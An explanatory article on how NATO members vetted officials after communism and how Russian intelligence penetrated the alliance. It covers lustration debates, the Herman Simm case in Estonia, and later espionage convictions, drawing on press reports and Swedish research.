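Romania's intelligence service told the press in 1994 that 17–18% of its staff had come from the Securitate, the communist secret police, according to *Information on ranks and training in the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI)*. The government's May 2002 criteria for access to NATO secrets excluded people with a proven role in political repression in collaboration with the Securitate. Like the Polish committees, the Romanian authorities looked mainly for officers who had harmed their fellow citizens. Someone who had spied abroad or worked closely with Moscow might have no such record.

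Critics thought the criteria were too vague and came too late. Cornel Ivanciuc, a journalist, told RFE/RL (2002) that the press had found nine former Securitate officers, all with an apparent role in repression, holding high posts in military intelligence. The head of military intelligence, Gheorghe Rotaru, conceded that at least some of the nine had worked briefly outside the Defence Ministry's structures. He also said that 53,000 army staff, more than 40% of the army's personnel, had received clearances over two years. He did not say how many had failed, so the figure does not show how strict the vetting was.

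The subject was so sensitive that Romania's Defence Ministry reminded journalists that "life is short" after newspapers reprinted a Wall Street Journal article about NATO's doubts, RFE/RL (2002) reported. One official assured parliament that Romania was dealing with former Securitate officers "together with our NATO partners", according to IWPR, a media development organisation, but defence officials said that NATO had not asked them during talks about such officers in the army.

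When Bulgaria's prime minister planned to make Brigo Asparuhov, a communist-era spy, his security adviser in 2003, the US ambassador objected and publicly asked him to consult the allies first. Asparuhov replied that he had worked with American and European services for six years after the fall of communism, and that they had rated the cooperation excellent. He blamed his political enemies for the objection.

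Such doubts continued after Bulgaria joined. Dempsey (2008) reported in the New York Times article *KGB-Trained Hungarian Has NATO Role* that Bulgaria's military attachés at NATO did not receive clearance for a certain level of intelligence. She does not report who refused them. Bulgaria would normally have decided on their NATO clearances, so the restriction may have concerned intelligence that other allies shared under their own rules.

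### A KGB graduate in the chair

Until 2002, Hungary barred anyone who had served in Moscow for more than a year from rising above the rank of department head. The rule had nothing to do with repression, but it addressed NATO's concern more directly than the Polish or Romanian tests did. It was crude, because it treated loyal diplomats and recruited agents alike. It ended when the Socialists, the successors to the Communist Party, won the 2002 election.

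In December 2007 Hungary's Socialist prime minister, Ferenc Gyurcsány, appointed Sándor Laborc to head the National Security Office, the country's civilian counterintelligence service. Laborc had studied at the KGB's Dzerzhinsky Academy in Moscow from 1983 to 1989. A parliamentary committee had considered his candidacy and did not give him a majority, but its vote was not binding.

The following month Laborc became chairman of the NATO committee where the heads of members' security services shared and analysed intelligence. The chairmanship rotated every year, and it was Hungary's turn. The appointment alarmed NATO diplomats, according to The New York Sun's *Nato Post For Ex-Spy Trained by KGB*.

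Their complaints were anonymous. One told Dempsey that he could not assume Laborc's attitudes had changed much, and predicted that some countries would withhold intelligence. Another thought one phone call from the American ambassador to NATO would have stopped the appointment. A senior East European diplomat said nobody had formally challenged it because that would have meant asking the Hungarian prime minister about Laborc's past. Gyurcsány's office could therefore say, apparently correctly, that "not a single ambassador protested".

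None of the diplomats she quoted offered evidence that Laborc was working for Russia. Péter Balázs, an economist who supported the government, argued that a stay in Moscow in the 1980s was no reason to sack someone twenty years later. That is a fair point about loyalty, but the chairman of an intelligence committee also needs the other members to speak freely, and Laborc's training made that less likely whatever his loyalties were.

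*Spooking the spooks* (Spear's, August 2009) reported that Laborc was due to resign as head of the Hungarian service on 1 September and linked his decision to a criminal investigation of a private security firm. VSquare reported that Hungary's service was still working to regain its allies' trust in 2026, when Péter Buda took over as intelligence chief.

### Montenegro

Montenegro, which joined NATO in June 2017, had been part of Yugoslavia, a communist state that broke with Moscow in 1948 and never joined the Warsaw Pact. Checking for KGB training would therefore have been less useful there than in Hungary. Recent contacts with Russia were a more relevant risk, and communist-era files could not reveal them. Montenegro had prepared under the same Membership Action Plan, so it also chose for itself whom to keep in its security service.

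### The case for and against lustration

In *Pl. ÚS 9/01* (2001), the Czech Constitutional Court defended lustration as still necessary twelve years after the revolution. The judges thought close ties to the old regime's repressive organs could still cast doubt on a person's loyalty and damage trust in public services. Kosař accepts that the law was justified in the 1990s but argues that it had become unconstitutional by 2008 because the transition to democracy was over.

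The risk of blackmail is a more practical argument for screening. Anyone who has the file can blackmail an official who hides past work for the secret police. Moscow might have copies, and some Polish officers took files home in 1989 and 1990 as a kind of insurance. Lustration can remove such an official from a sensitive post, and once the past is public, the file gives its holder much less leverage.

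The Czech exemption for elected politicians leaves part of this risk in place. Critics alleged that during the 2008 presidential election, someone used the threat of exposure to blackmail a member of parliament who cast a decisive vote.

Opponents of lustration argue that it deprives a state of skilled people, and Poland's experience with military intelligence supports them. Parliament dissolved the service in 2006, and its two successors were largely closed to experienced officers. In February 2007 a commission led by the politician Antoni Macierewicz published a report alleging that the old service was full of Russian agents. The report included an unverified list of agents, which contained many errors but also named some agents who were still active. According to *Transformation of State Security and Intelligence Services in Poland*, the report weakened military intelligence for years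 and left Polish soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan without counterintelligence protection. Most people who sued over false accusations won.

Much of this harm came from publishing names and methods, and a government can replace staff without doing that. But replacing everyone was probably never realistic. Even Czechoslovakia and East Germany did not fully manage it, according to Bereszyński's summary of Tomasz Kozłowski's history. Poland's new Office struggled to recruit outsiders, many of whom did not want to work for a service that looked like the old one. Some of the officers who lost their jobs joined organised crime.

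The surviving files are also misleading. In its last months, the Polish secret police destroyed or removed mainly the files of agents it was still using, because it lacked time to go through those already in the archive. An informer dropped as useless in 1975 may therefore be easier to expose than one who was valuable until the end. This is a serious problem for security officers, because the most capable agents are the most likely to have a clean record.

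Being listed in the StB's register did not prove that someone had collaborated. The register included "candidates" for collaboration, most of whom did not know that the StB was interested in them. The 1991 law treated candidates as suspects until the federal Constitutional Court struck out the category in 1992. In June 1990, just before the first free election, a deputy interior minister publicly accused Josef Bartončík, the leader of a rival party, of having worked for the StB, with no evidence beyond the register.

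Other helpers never appeared in the register. Tomek describes factory managers and officials who openly supported the regime and gave the StB information when it asked. He also mentions a man with a clean lustration certificate who had informed on a fellow citizen. The man joined the Czech police in the 1990s and worked in the office that investigated communist crimes.

For NATO's purposes, these faults make lustration a weak substitute for ordinary vetting, though a useful addition to it. Lustration can remove people with a known and compromising past, and it shows allies that a government is willing to act. But national files mainly recorded work for the national service, so the best evidence of an officer's secret ties to the KGB would be in Moscow, much as the proof against Rainer Rupp was in East Berlin.

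Checking old files also could not identify people whom Russia recruited after 1991. When Estonia, a former Soviet republic, joined NATO in 2004, Herman Simm, a defence official it trusted with the alliance's secrets, was already spying for Russia.

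## How did Herman Simm spy from inside Estonia's clearance system?

Herman Simm headed Estonia's National Security Authority, the office responsible for NATO secrets and clearances there, from June 2004 to November 2006. Throughout that time he also worked for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Simm was one of the officials who granted clearances, unlike Georges Pâques and Rainer Rupp, who had to get past such officials.

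Most of the firm dates and figures in the case come from the *Annual Review 2008* of the Security Police, Estonia's counterintelligence service. The Security Police caught Simm, but they had also been legally responsible for vetting him, so they had a reason to defend the vetting.

### From the Soviet police to the defence ministry

Simm joined the militia, the Soviet police, in Tallinn in 1966, when he was 19. By 1990 he was a colonel with 44 commendations. The KGB made routine contact with him in 1968 and came back in 1985, when he became a trusted informant and helped to watch foreigners visiting Estonia. The Security Police found that he had volunteered much of this help.

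Simm still came out of the Soviet collapse looking like a patriot. According to *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy* (Schmid and Ulrich, 2010), an article in the German magazine Der Spiegel, he organised the defence of the seat of government in Tallinn when communist hardliners attacked it in May 1990. He became head of the national police in December 1994 but lost the post less than six months later amid corruption allegations, which he denied. He turned down a more junior post.

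Accounts of his recruitment differ. Simm said that he went to Tunisia on impulse in July 1995 and that Valeri Zentsov, an acquaintance from his KGB days, approached him in a market. He said Zentsov threatened to reveal Simm's KGB past, and that after four beers he agreed to spy if he got his rank of colonel back. He also said he had feared that the Russians would poison him, according to *Herman Simm, story of a Russian deep cover mole IV*, a column in Eesti Elu, an Estonian newspaper in Canada.

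The Security Police believed that Simm accepted at once, without being blackmailed, because he resented losing his job, craved recognition and wanted money. NATO's investigators considered a third possibility, that he had never stopped working for Moscow and had stayed in Estonia as a sleeper agent. Simm had an obvious motive to present himself as a victim, but no published evidence rules out the sleeper theory.

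He started work at the defence ministry on 3 August 1995.

| Period | Post at the defence ministry |
|---|---|
| August 1995 to August 1996 | Head of the information analysis bureau |
| August 1996 to January 2001 | Head of the service that looked after state secrets |
| February 2001 to May 2004 | Head of the state secrets protection department |
| June 2004 to November 2006 | Head of the security department and the National Security Authority |
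| November 2006 to March 2008 | Adviser |

The law at the time gave the Security Police ten days for a background check. They found nothing against Simm, and he held a top-secret clearance from November 1995 to May 2008. The Security Police argue in their review that the SVR had not yet recruited him when they checked him. That could be true only of the first check, because he passed several later ones and the same review dates his treason from the summer of 1995.

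The first check was also difficult because the KGB left no lists in Estonia of its officers or agents. A vetter could see that Simm had been a Soviet policeman but could not look up what he had done for the KGB. A Soviet career was not unusual either. Even in 2009, Estonia's prime minister was a former communist official and its interior minister had come up through the same law-enforcement system as Simm (Lobjakas, 2009, *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole*).

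### Handlers, meetings and money

Zentsov was Simm's first handler, the officer who gave him instructions and collected his material. He lived in Estonia on temporary residence permits and posed as a businessman. At first Simm had little to offer him beyond gossip about the country's leaders and their personal problems. Later Simm photographed documents and put the film in empty red or orange drink cartons. He crumpled the cartons and dropped them in park bins, using each bin only once.

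In 1999 Estonia did not extend the permit of Zentsov, a Russian intelligence officer. He stayed for 57 days without a permit, and the authorities deported him that autumn without discovering that he was running an agent in the defence ministry. Zentsov remained Simm's handler until November 2001, when he told Simm at a meeting in Helsinki that he was retiring.

His successor, Sergei Yakovlev, was an illegal, an intelligence officer who lives abroad under a false identity and without diplomatic cover. He travelled as a Portuguese citizen named Antonio de Jesus Amurett Graf. Security services watch Russian embassies closely, but a Portuguese businessman could cross Europe without attracting much attention. After a first meeting at a railway station outside Tallinn, the two men met only abroad, during Simm's holidays and business trips.

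Before each meeting, Simm called Yakovlev's pager from a public telephone and entered his own number, 242, followed by 55 if all was well or 77 if there was a problem. He never had to send 77. The two men avoided meeting in Britain because it had too many cameras and in Norway because it was too expensive. Schmid and Ulrich count 14 meetings with Yakovlev and appear to count another 16 with Zentsov, although the Security Police had confirmed only 15 in all by early 2009.

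The SVR paid Simm about €1,000 a month under Yakovlev, plus €200 for health care. The Security Police could prove payments of 1.3 million Estonian kroons (roughly €83,000). Nearly seven years at the monthly rate would come to more than that, even without the Zentsov years, so he probably received more than the police could prove.

Yakovlev also appealed to Simm's vanity. In 2006 he showed Simm a Russian medal on a computer screen and told him he was now a major general. That February, Simm had received Estonia's Order of the White Star at the presidential palace. At their last meeting, Yakovlev told him that the Russian rank and medals had never existed.

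### A spy in charge of secrecy

Estonia's National Security Authority dates from 1995, according to its own account, and moved from the State Chancellery to the defence ministry in 2001, the year Simm took over the ministry's department for protecting state secrets. Schmid and Ulrich write that Simm set up the authority, but it already existed when he took that post.

Simm had a large part in preparing Estonia for NATO. He helped set up the system for handling the alliance's documents, according to The Irish Times' *'Catastrophic' situation after Estonian unmasked as spy*. Britain trained him in security practice at Chicksands, a defence intelligence base, and some people thought Estonia came to handle secrets better than several older NATO members (Eesti Elu's *Herman Simm, story of a Russian deep cover mole III*). Experts who checked the system before Estonia joined in March 2004 found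 that it met NATO's requirements. They may well have been right, since a Russian agent can still write good rules for registries and safes.

Simm ran Estonia's National Security Authority, which gave him advantages that an ordinary spy does not have. Its main tasks were to exchange secret information with other states, NATO and the European Union, and to issue the certificates that officials needed to read it.

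Between 2004 and 2006, every document that NATO and its members sent to Estonia passed through Simm's hands, according to *An important Russian spy in NATO released* (2019) by the Warsaw Institute, a Polish think tank. Unlike Rupp, who was an economist, Simm did not need an excuse to see a document. He decided who needed to know, so the need-to-know rule gave little protection against him.

Simm could also see his colleagues' weaknesses, because the ministry's vetting questionnaires covered private life in detail. Part of the case against him was that he had collected personal data that could help a foreign service recruit other Estonians. Schmid and Ulrich mention a list of up to 60 questions about candidates, including their hobbies and any weakness for cars, women or alcohol, but leave it unclear whether the list belonged to the ministry or the SVR. Leivat (2015), in *Portrait of a well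 placed mole, Herman Simm revisited*, takes it to be the SVR's. Either organization's list would have looked much the same, because vetters and recruiters both want to know who drinks too much or needs money. Estonian officials have not said publicly whether Russia recruited anyone with Simm's help.

Simm also attended the annual security conferences at NATO's military headquarters in Mons, and counterespionage conferences in 2006 and 2007. At the 2006 counterespionage conference, in the Dutch town of Brunssum, participants received a CD with the names of known and suspected Russian spies and details of double agents. Simm passed it to the SVR and received a €5,000 bonus. He also knew how allies judged candidates for clearance, so the SVR could coach other agents on which parts of their past to hide.

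Finally, Simm controlled much of his own supervision. Aftercare depends on people reporting odd behaviour to a security officer, and he was the defence ministry's chief security officer. He carried documents to NATO headquarters by hand, kept them overnight in hotels and opened sealed envelopes alone, all against his own rules. Eesti Elu reports that nobody dared confront him and that he could have troublesome juniors transferred or dismissed.

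The same problem extended to the allies. If a NATO body had doubts about Simm, the normal channel led to his own office.

Simm could not simply invent a clean record for another Russian agent, because the Security Police carried out most background investigations and the general staff carried out those for the armed forces. The charges against him did not include clearing another agent. A spy who also headed the investigating service would have been even more dangerous, because he could have altered the findings before anyone else saw them.

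### The warnings

In 2000 Major Riho Ühtegi, the head of military intelligence, thought Simm was taking too much interest in military services outside his responsibilities, and asked Jüri Pihl, the director of the Security Police, to check him. The Warsaw Institute does not report what Pihl did in response. Simm was promoted in 2001.

By October 2008 Pihl was interior minister, and he publicly defended the vetting. He said Simm had passed "very serious checks" as recently as the first half of 2007, and that any sign of trouble with his finances or mental health would have led to closer scrutiny (Withers 2008, *Simm had security clearance in 2007*).

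Simm's wealth was a warning sign. He owned half a dozen properties in Tallinn, a villa and a farm, collected paintings and took frequent holidays. The payments that the police proved, spread over 13 years, would not have covered all this. He may have received much more from the SVR, bought property cheaply in the 1990s, or earned money elsewhere. Schmid and Ulrich report that Germany's foreign intelligence service paid him well for information about Russians and organised crime in the Baltic states. Whichever explanation is right, a vetter would have had good reason to ask where the money came from.

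Pihl added that NATO partners had also checked Simm exhaustively. *Portrait of a well placed mole* (Leivat, 2016) names the services of Finland, Denmark, Germany, Norway, Britain and the United States. Such checks were not part of NATO's normal procedure, and neither source describes what they involved. Even thorough checks might have found little, because the evidence against Simm was in Moscow and in his country house.

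The signs look more obvious now than they did at the time. A security chief has plausible reasons to ask about other departments, travel and carry secret papers, and Simm's occasional rants against Russia supported his reputation as a patriot. Ühtegi's warning, the property and the broken rules would have looked worse if considered together, but Simm himself was the official best placed to connect them.

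### Discovery and sentence

It is not publicly known why Western services began to suspect Simm. The Irish Times reported that his handler had tried to recruit someone in another NATO country, and that this person reported the approach, which led investigators to Simm. The Security Police have not confirmed this. Their review does thank members of the public who reported Yakovlev's attempts to make contacts in Estonia, so the handler's approaches to people probably helped lead investigators to Simm. A government source told Withers that officials had known for some time that there was a spy but could not identify him.

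Simm left the ministry on 31 March 2008 and lost his clearance on 13 May. The Security Police opened a criminal case on 26 May, and the FBI and German intelligence took part in the investigation, code-named White Knight. Simm later said he had sensed the suspicion and asked the Russians to get him out, as they had promised, but they refused.

On 16 September Yakovlev called Simm's mobile phone for the first time, to cancel a meeting because he was ill. The police recorded the call and arrested Simm three days later outside a shopping centre near Tallinn. They searched his homes and found secret documents, cameras, memory sticks and a computer with pictures of papers he had passed on. He confessed immediately.

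Yakovlev disappeared. One rumour was that he had defected to the United States, while a French magazine's sources suggested that he was under arrest and awaiting an exchange. If he was already cooperating with the West, that would explain his careless phone call. But the investigation had begun nearly four months earlier, and Estonia publicly treated him as a wanted man.

On 25 February 2009 Harju County Court sentenced Simm to twelve and a half years in prison, close to the maximum of fifteen. He had agreed to a plea bargain, which the Security Police favoured because a full trial could have lasted a year in the first court alone, and participants would have needed clearances to see the evidence. As a result, the public never heard a court test the evidence in detail. Prosecutors dropped the case against his wife, saying they did not have enough evidence.

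### How much damage did he do?

Schmid and Ulrich reported in Der Spiegel in 2010 that NATO, in a classified 141-page assessment, called Simm the "most damaging" spy "in Alliance history" and concluded that nobody had ever betrayed so many military secrets for so long. The losses included intelligence reports, secret military plans, work against terrorism and foreign spies, and details of how NATO installs, maintains, buys and uses its encryption systems.

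Estonian officials gave a milder account. Raivo Aeg, the director of the Security Police, told Estonian television the day after Simm was sentenced that there had been "no irreversible catastrophe". He called the damage fragmentary and said nobody would have to rebuild any system from scratch. Officials also said neither Estonia nor its allies had lost any agents because of the case. But Aeg's agency wrote in its annual review that security systems, working methods and information protection needed reassessing or rebuilding.

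The evidence for the court case was also narrower than NATO's description suggests. The Security Police counted the classified documents that Simm had collected for the SVR:

| Origin | Restricted | Confidential | Secret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 4 | 1 | 19 | 24 |
| Other states and international organisations | 82 | 247 | 33 | 362 |

They also counted at least 2,908 documents for internal use, which were sensitive but not state secrets. This explains why the prosecutor-general spoke of "a few hundred" classified documents while many press reports gave a figure in the thousands.

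Simm had a top-secret clearance, but none of the documents in the table is top secret. Rupp took 1,737 documents over about twelve years, including some that were top secret. Simm spied for thirteen years, but Estonia was in NATO for only the last four and a half. Judging by the public figures, Simm probably did not betray more of NATO's secrets than Rupp did, or spy on NATO for longer.

The police figures are minimums, however. Most of the proof came from computers and memory devices, which would not have contained the film that Simm dropped in a park bin in 1998. A prosecutor must also prove that a particular document reached Russia, whereas a NATO assessor deciding whether to replace an encryption system has to assume that anything Simm could have copied did so. The document count also excludes his knowledge of people and procedures.

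Some of the more dramatic claims rest on weak evidence. Yakovlev told Simm that the Brunssum CD had gone straight to Vladimir Putin's desk, but he also told him that he was a general. Even if the CD did reach Moscow with details of double agents, it could still be true that nobody lost an agent, because the SVR might have chosen not to act on those details to protect its source.

The effect on cyber security is also uncertain. NATO's report reportedly concluded that Simm had made the alliance "more vulnerable to cyber threats and attacks". The newspaper Eesti Elu writes that NATO blamed his leaks for the three weeks of cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007, but this probably overstates the finding, since Schmid and Ulrich mention those attacks only as a sign of how serious the threat was. Lobjakas thought it unlikely that Simm had seriously compromised NATO's cyber-defence project, because he had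 moved to a different post by then. But Simm kept his clearance as an adviser and went to a counterespionage conference in 2007, so he still had access after the move.

NATO has not published the assessment, so outsiders cannot see the reasoning behind its verdict. Its visible response was to withdraw the accreditation of two Russian diplomats at its headquarters (Associated Press, 2019).

### What Estonia changed, and Simm's release

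In January 2009 the Security Police took over background checks in the armed forces from the general staff. After that, only the Security Police and the Information Board, Estonia's foreign intelligence service, vetted people for access to the country's secrets. The Information Board vetted its own staff, but the two agencies vetted each other's leaders. This was a sensible precaution against a spy at the top of a vetting service, since neither agency's head could approve their own clearance.

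The change came from a law on the organisation of the armed forces, and the Security Police do not present it as a response to Simm. On 1 January 2017 the National Security Authority moved from the defence ministry to the Foreign Intelligence Service, but its published history gives no reason, so this later reform cannot be assumed to be a response to him either. The clearest response officials acknowledged was work on the security systems Simm had compromised. In their review, the Security Police also warned against expecting too much of background checks, which they called "not a miracle remedy".

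The court had ordered Simm to pay the defence ministry about 20 million kroons (€1.3 million) in damages. A large part remained unpaid even after all his assets were sold, according to Niibek's 2025 University of Tartu thesis on measuring the damage from espionage, *Kahju käsitlus riigivastastes kuritegudes*.

Simm asked for early release several times. A court refused one request because he might pass on secrets he still remembered, although it thought this unlikely (ERR News' *Simm fights court decision not to release him early*). On 5 December 2019 Tartu County Court granted his release, citing his age, his poor health and his very limited access to anything a foreign state would want. He left prison on 23 December, after more than eleven years, and was on probation until March 2021, according to ERR News' *Convicted traitor Herman Simm released early from prison*.

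The prosecutor's office and the prison service supported the decision to release Simm. The foreign minister, Urmas Reinsalu, called it incomprehensible and wanted the law to allow life sentences for traitors. The justice minister, Raivo Aeg, who had led the Security Police when they arrested Simm, also opposed it.

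## How has Russia recruited officials with NATO access since 2014?

By the time Herman Simm left prison in December 2019, courts in Portugal and Estonia had convicted two more officials of passing NATO secrets to Russia. Courts in Italy and Germany have since convicted two military officers of spying for Moscow. Russian intelligence paid some of these men and blackmailed one, and another volunteered to spy.

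| Person | Post | How he came to spy | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frederico Carvalhão Gil, Portugal | Officer in the domestic intelligence service | For money | 7 years 4 months (2018) |
| Deniss Metsavas, Estonia | Army major | Sexual blackmail, with payment | 15 years 6 months (2019) |
| Walter Biot, Italy | Navy officer in the defence ministry | For money | 29 years from a military court, 20 from a civilian one (both 2024) |
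| Thomas H., Germany | Captain in the military procurement office | Volunteered | 3 years 6 months (2024) |

Governments rarely publish the level of a spy's clearance. The papers that a spy handled at work give a rough idea.

### Two arrests in Rome

Carvalhão Gil had once led a division of the SIS, Portugal's domestic intelligence service. The SVR, which also ran Simm, recruited him to sell state secrets he could access through his job, according to a prosecution statement in The Portugal News. Prosecutors said he met three times with Sergey Pozdnyakov, whom they described as an SVR officer.

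Portuguese investigators learned of a planned meeting. In 2016 Italian police arrested Carvalhão Gil and his contact in Rome in a joint sting, and Carvalhão Gil allegedly had secret documents about NATO and the European Union with him, according to Euronews' *Former Portuguese security official arrested in NATO spy case* (2016). Like Simm, he had met his contact abroad, which made sense because his colleagues in Lisbon were the people most likely to recognise a Russian intelligence officer.

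A Lisbon court convicted him of espionage, breach of state secrets and corruption in a session closed to reporters (Portugal Resident's *Closed judgement sees spy condemned to seven years four months in jail*). He had always maintained his innocence. Portugal wanted to try Pozdnyakov too, but Italy, which had cooperated with Portugal on the arrest, found no case to answer under its own law and released him.

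Biot, a frigate captain, was also caught in Rome, where he worked in the defence ministry's strategic analysis section. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that a witness told a military court the section dealt with highly sensitive operations, including NATO's. Three undercover videos from mid-March 2021 show him taking photographs with his phone in his office. Police arrested him in a car park as he passed information to a Russian embassy employee.

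For €5,000, the Russians would have received a memory card with 181 images, 47 of them marked "NATO secret" and 57 "NATO confidential", according to Kyiv Independent's *Italy sentences ex-navy officer to 20 years over spying for Russia*. Military prosecutors counted 19 documents, so many of the images were probably single pages.

Biot's lawyer denied that he had handed over anything sensitive. The military prosecutor asked for a life sentence and spoke of "sorry greed", according to Geo News' *Italian officer given 30-year jail term for selling secrets to Russia*. The military court sentenced him to 30 years in March 2023, and an appeal court reduced this to 29 years in January 2024 (ANSA's *Navy officer sentenced to 29 years for spying for Russia* (2024)). Ten days before the appeal ruling, a civilian court had sentenced him to 20 years for espionage and bribery in the same affair. His lawyer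 told AFP, in a report carried by SpaceWar, that nobody could be judged twice for the same crime, and that Italy's highest appeals court would have to decide which ruling took precedence.

NATO's minimum checks for a SECRET clearance don't include the candidate's finances, so a state could follow the rules and never learn that an officer needed money. Italy was free to check more than the minimum. But financial checks identify people with money problems, and someone without them may also be willing to spy for €5,000.

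### A false accusation

Russia coerced an Estonian officer with a fabricated rape allegation while he was in Russia, according to Breached.company, a website that has summarised recent Swedish research on espionage. The officer is almost certainly Metsavas, a major who had served with NATO troops in Afghanistan. He passed information for a decade to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, which paid him for it (Estonian World's *A former Estonian military officer found guilty of treason*).

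Most of the material was state secrets, according to ERR News' *Harju court finds Metsavas and Volin guilty of treason*. It also included "classified external information", Estonia's term for secrets it receives from other states and from organisations such as NATO. The court heard the case behind closed doors, so the public knows little about individual documents.

Estonia's Internal Security Service arrested Metsavas on 3 September 2018. The same service, then called the Security Police in English, had arrested Simm in 2008. It took over vetting in the armed forces soon after Simm's arrest, but Metsavas kept his access for more than nine years after that.

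The accusation against him was false and came from another country, so Estonian police files would not have shown it. He was the only person in Estonia who could have reported it, and he had good reason to fear that nobody would believe him. NATO's criteria sensibly penalize candidates for conduct that invites blackmail, but they may also discourage reporting, because an officer who expects to lose his clearance for reporting a threat may prefer to give in to it. A government that promised to protect officers who came forward early would take away much of the blackmailer's power.

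The GRU's hold on Metsavas probably grew with time, because once his father, Pjotr Volin, was also working for the agency, a confession by Metsavas would have sent both men to prison. Volin worked for the GRU for about half as long as his son and received a six-year sentence.

### A ring of colleagues in Sofia

On 18 March 2021, Bulgarian counterintelligence arrested six people on suspicion of spying for Russia. Prosecutors have indicted all six. The alleged leader, Ivan Iliev, was a longtime military intelligence officer who had trained with the GRU under communism and held managerial posts after 1989, according to *Bulgaria* (2021), an analysis by the Warsaw think tank OSW.

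The other suspects had reached senior positions. *Six People Indicted for Espionage*, from the Bulgarian state news agency BTA, lists two serving military intelligence officers, a directorate chief at the defence ministry and a senior administrator in parliament. Prosecutors allege that Iliev spent years recruiting people with unlimited access to Bulgarian, NATO and EU secrets. BNR, the national radio, reported that his wife, a dual Bulgarian-Russian citizen, was the link to the Russian embassy. One suspect confessed and was free on bail soon after the arrests.

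If the allegations are true, most members of the ring may never have needed to meet a Russian, because they dealt with a fellow Bulgarian from their own profession. They could have answered a vetter's questions about foreign contacts honestly without exposing the ring.

Iliev's own past was easier to see. His GRU training took place at least 14 years before the country joined NATO. Many officers with a similar background served loyally after 1989, so the training alone would not have shown that he was a spy, but it was a good reason to pay attention to his friendships in the ministry.

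### Men who offered themselves

Thomas H., whose surname German courts withhold for privacy, approached Russia without being recruited. He was a 54-year-old captain in the office that buys and maintains the German armed forces' equipment. On 3 May 2023 he copied 123 documents, including 1,400 pages of classified material, onto a CD. The next day someone photographed him dropping an envelope into the letter box of the Russian consulate in Bonn, according to Nordot. He claimed that the CD wasn't in the envelope, but the judges didn't believe him.

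He had also offered Russia further cooperation. Federal police and military counterintelligence arrested him that August. At his trial he confessed and said he had feared a nuclear war over Ukraine and wanted to keep his family safe, according to JURIST's *Ex-German Army officer sentenced to 3.5 years in prison* (2024). The court in Düsseldorf gave him the three and a half years that prosecutors had requested, a small fraction of Biot's sentence. The two cases involved different material and different countries' laws, so the difference in sentences does not show that one man did more damage.

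A frightened captain is hard for vetters to detect. He went to the consulate only 14 months after the invasion of Ukraine, so a check in 2020 could not have asked him how he felt about the invasion. He also had no handler yet who could have given him away. The best chance of catching a volunteer is often when he makes contact, because counterintelligence services watch the places where he is likely to do it.

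In July 2026, a Swedish court convicted another admirer of Russia of attempted espionage and ordered psychiatric care. The 34-year-old had worked for the Swedish armed forces as a consultant and wanted to become Russian, according to *Svensker gik alt for langt* (Trolle, 2026). *Efter spiondomen* (Gräsberg, 2026) quotes the prosecutor as saying the case showed how well Sweden and its security service could handle such matters. The charge was only an attempt, which is encouraging, but someone who tells people he wants to be Russian is easier to notice than Simm was.

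Estonia has also become quicker at catching spies, at least in one case. Ivan Dmitriev, a member of its defence forces, worked with a Russian intelligence officer for about three months, between March and May 2025, compared with ten years for Metsavas. By October, Dmitriev had pleaded guilty and been sentenced to four years and eleven months, according to Kyiv Independent's *Estonian court sentences soldier for spying for Russia* (2025).

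### The jeweller in Naples

Olga Kolobova got close to NATO officers while running a jewellery business in Naples under the name Maria Adela Kuhfeldt Rivera. NATO has a joint force command in Naples, and the US Navy has a large base there. Her cover included no security clearance or government job. Like Simm's second handler, she was an illegal, but she worked for the GRU.

According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the investigative group Bellingcat identified her by comparing public information with leaked databases. The most telling clue was her Russian passport number, which was one digit away from that of another GRU passport. The jewellery she sold as her own design came from cheap Chinese wholesalers.

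She claimed to have been born in Peru to a German father who had left the family and a mother who had abandoned her in Moscow during the 1980 Olympics. When she applied for Peruvian papers, the authorities rejected her baptism record because the church was built nine years after the supposed baptism. The GRU kept the false identity anyway, assuming nobody would check, according to The Brussels Times' *From Russia with love*.

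In 2015 the spy, posing as a Peruvian jeweller, became secretary of a Lions Club in Naples, a branch of an international charity network. A German NATO officer had founded the branch, and through it she made friends with several officials from the NATO command in the city (The Debrief's *Russian spy successfully infiltrated NATO command circles*). Nobody in Naples had a duty to check her background, because vetters examine people who apply for access to secrets, which a charity's secretary has no need to do. Her friends had presumably passed their own checks, and a well-connected jeweller would not have looked like a contact worth reporting.

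What she learned from them is unclear. Even if no officer discussed secrets with her, she could have told Moscow who was lonely, who drank, who was short of money and who was about to be promoted. A Russian intelligence officer working from an embassy could then have used those details to choose whom to approach.

A university post can offer similar access, because a professor of political theory can ask officials about policy without arousing much curiosity. Viacheslav Morozov, a Russian citizen who held such a post in Estonia, spied for Moscow for 14 years, according to *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin's spies* (Fitzwilliam, 2024).

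### What the Swedish studies found

So few cases cannot show how typical any of these routes is. The best wider evidence comes from two studies of espionage in Europe by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI).

The first, by Michael Jonsson and Jakob Gustafsson, covers infiltration and insider espionage from 2010 to 2021. They identified 62 people, of whom courts had convicted 42, according to FOI's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022). Nearly two-thirds of the incidents took place in the Baltic states and Poland, according to PISM, a Polish research institute. In *Espionage by Europeans* (2024), a later article on the convictions, Jonsson found that the spies were overwhelmingly male and middle-aged, that most worked outside defence and intelligence agencies, and that Russia was by far the main instigator.

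The second study, published in 2026, covers 70 people convicted in 20 countries between 2008 and 2024. It draws on public sources and interviews with prosecutors and journalists. Russia was behind 47 of the cases and China behind six. The convicted spies were 21 to 82 years old, with an average age of 48, according to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*. Only four were women.

Forty-one of the 70 spies received money, from small sums for a single task to more than €100,000. Others acted out of ideology, under pressure or because they resented an employer. A security guard at the British embassy in Berlin, for example, had become depressed during the pandemic lockdowns. These motives overlap, as they did for Metsavas, whom the GRU both threatened and paid. About a third worked with someone else, such as a partner or colleague.

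Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex* found no case in which a foreign service had used alcohol or drug problems for blackmail, though NATO's clearance criteria include both. The criteria are still useful, because they may have kept such people away from secrets, and a heavy drinker can also be careless. But the finding suggests that a vetter with limited time should worry more about money and grievances.

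The figures on access matter most for NATO and are the hardest to establish. According to Breached.company's summary of the 2026 study, nearly half of the cases involved insiders with security clearances, or roughly two convictions a year across all 20 countries. The summary also reports that 72.6% of the spies were civilian employees and 16.1% were military. Those percentages match 45 and 10 people out of 62, so they probably leave out several of the 70. Jonsson found that most spies worked outside defence and intelligence, but many of them could still have had clearances, since foreign ministries, parliaments and private firms also employ cleared people.

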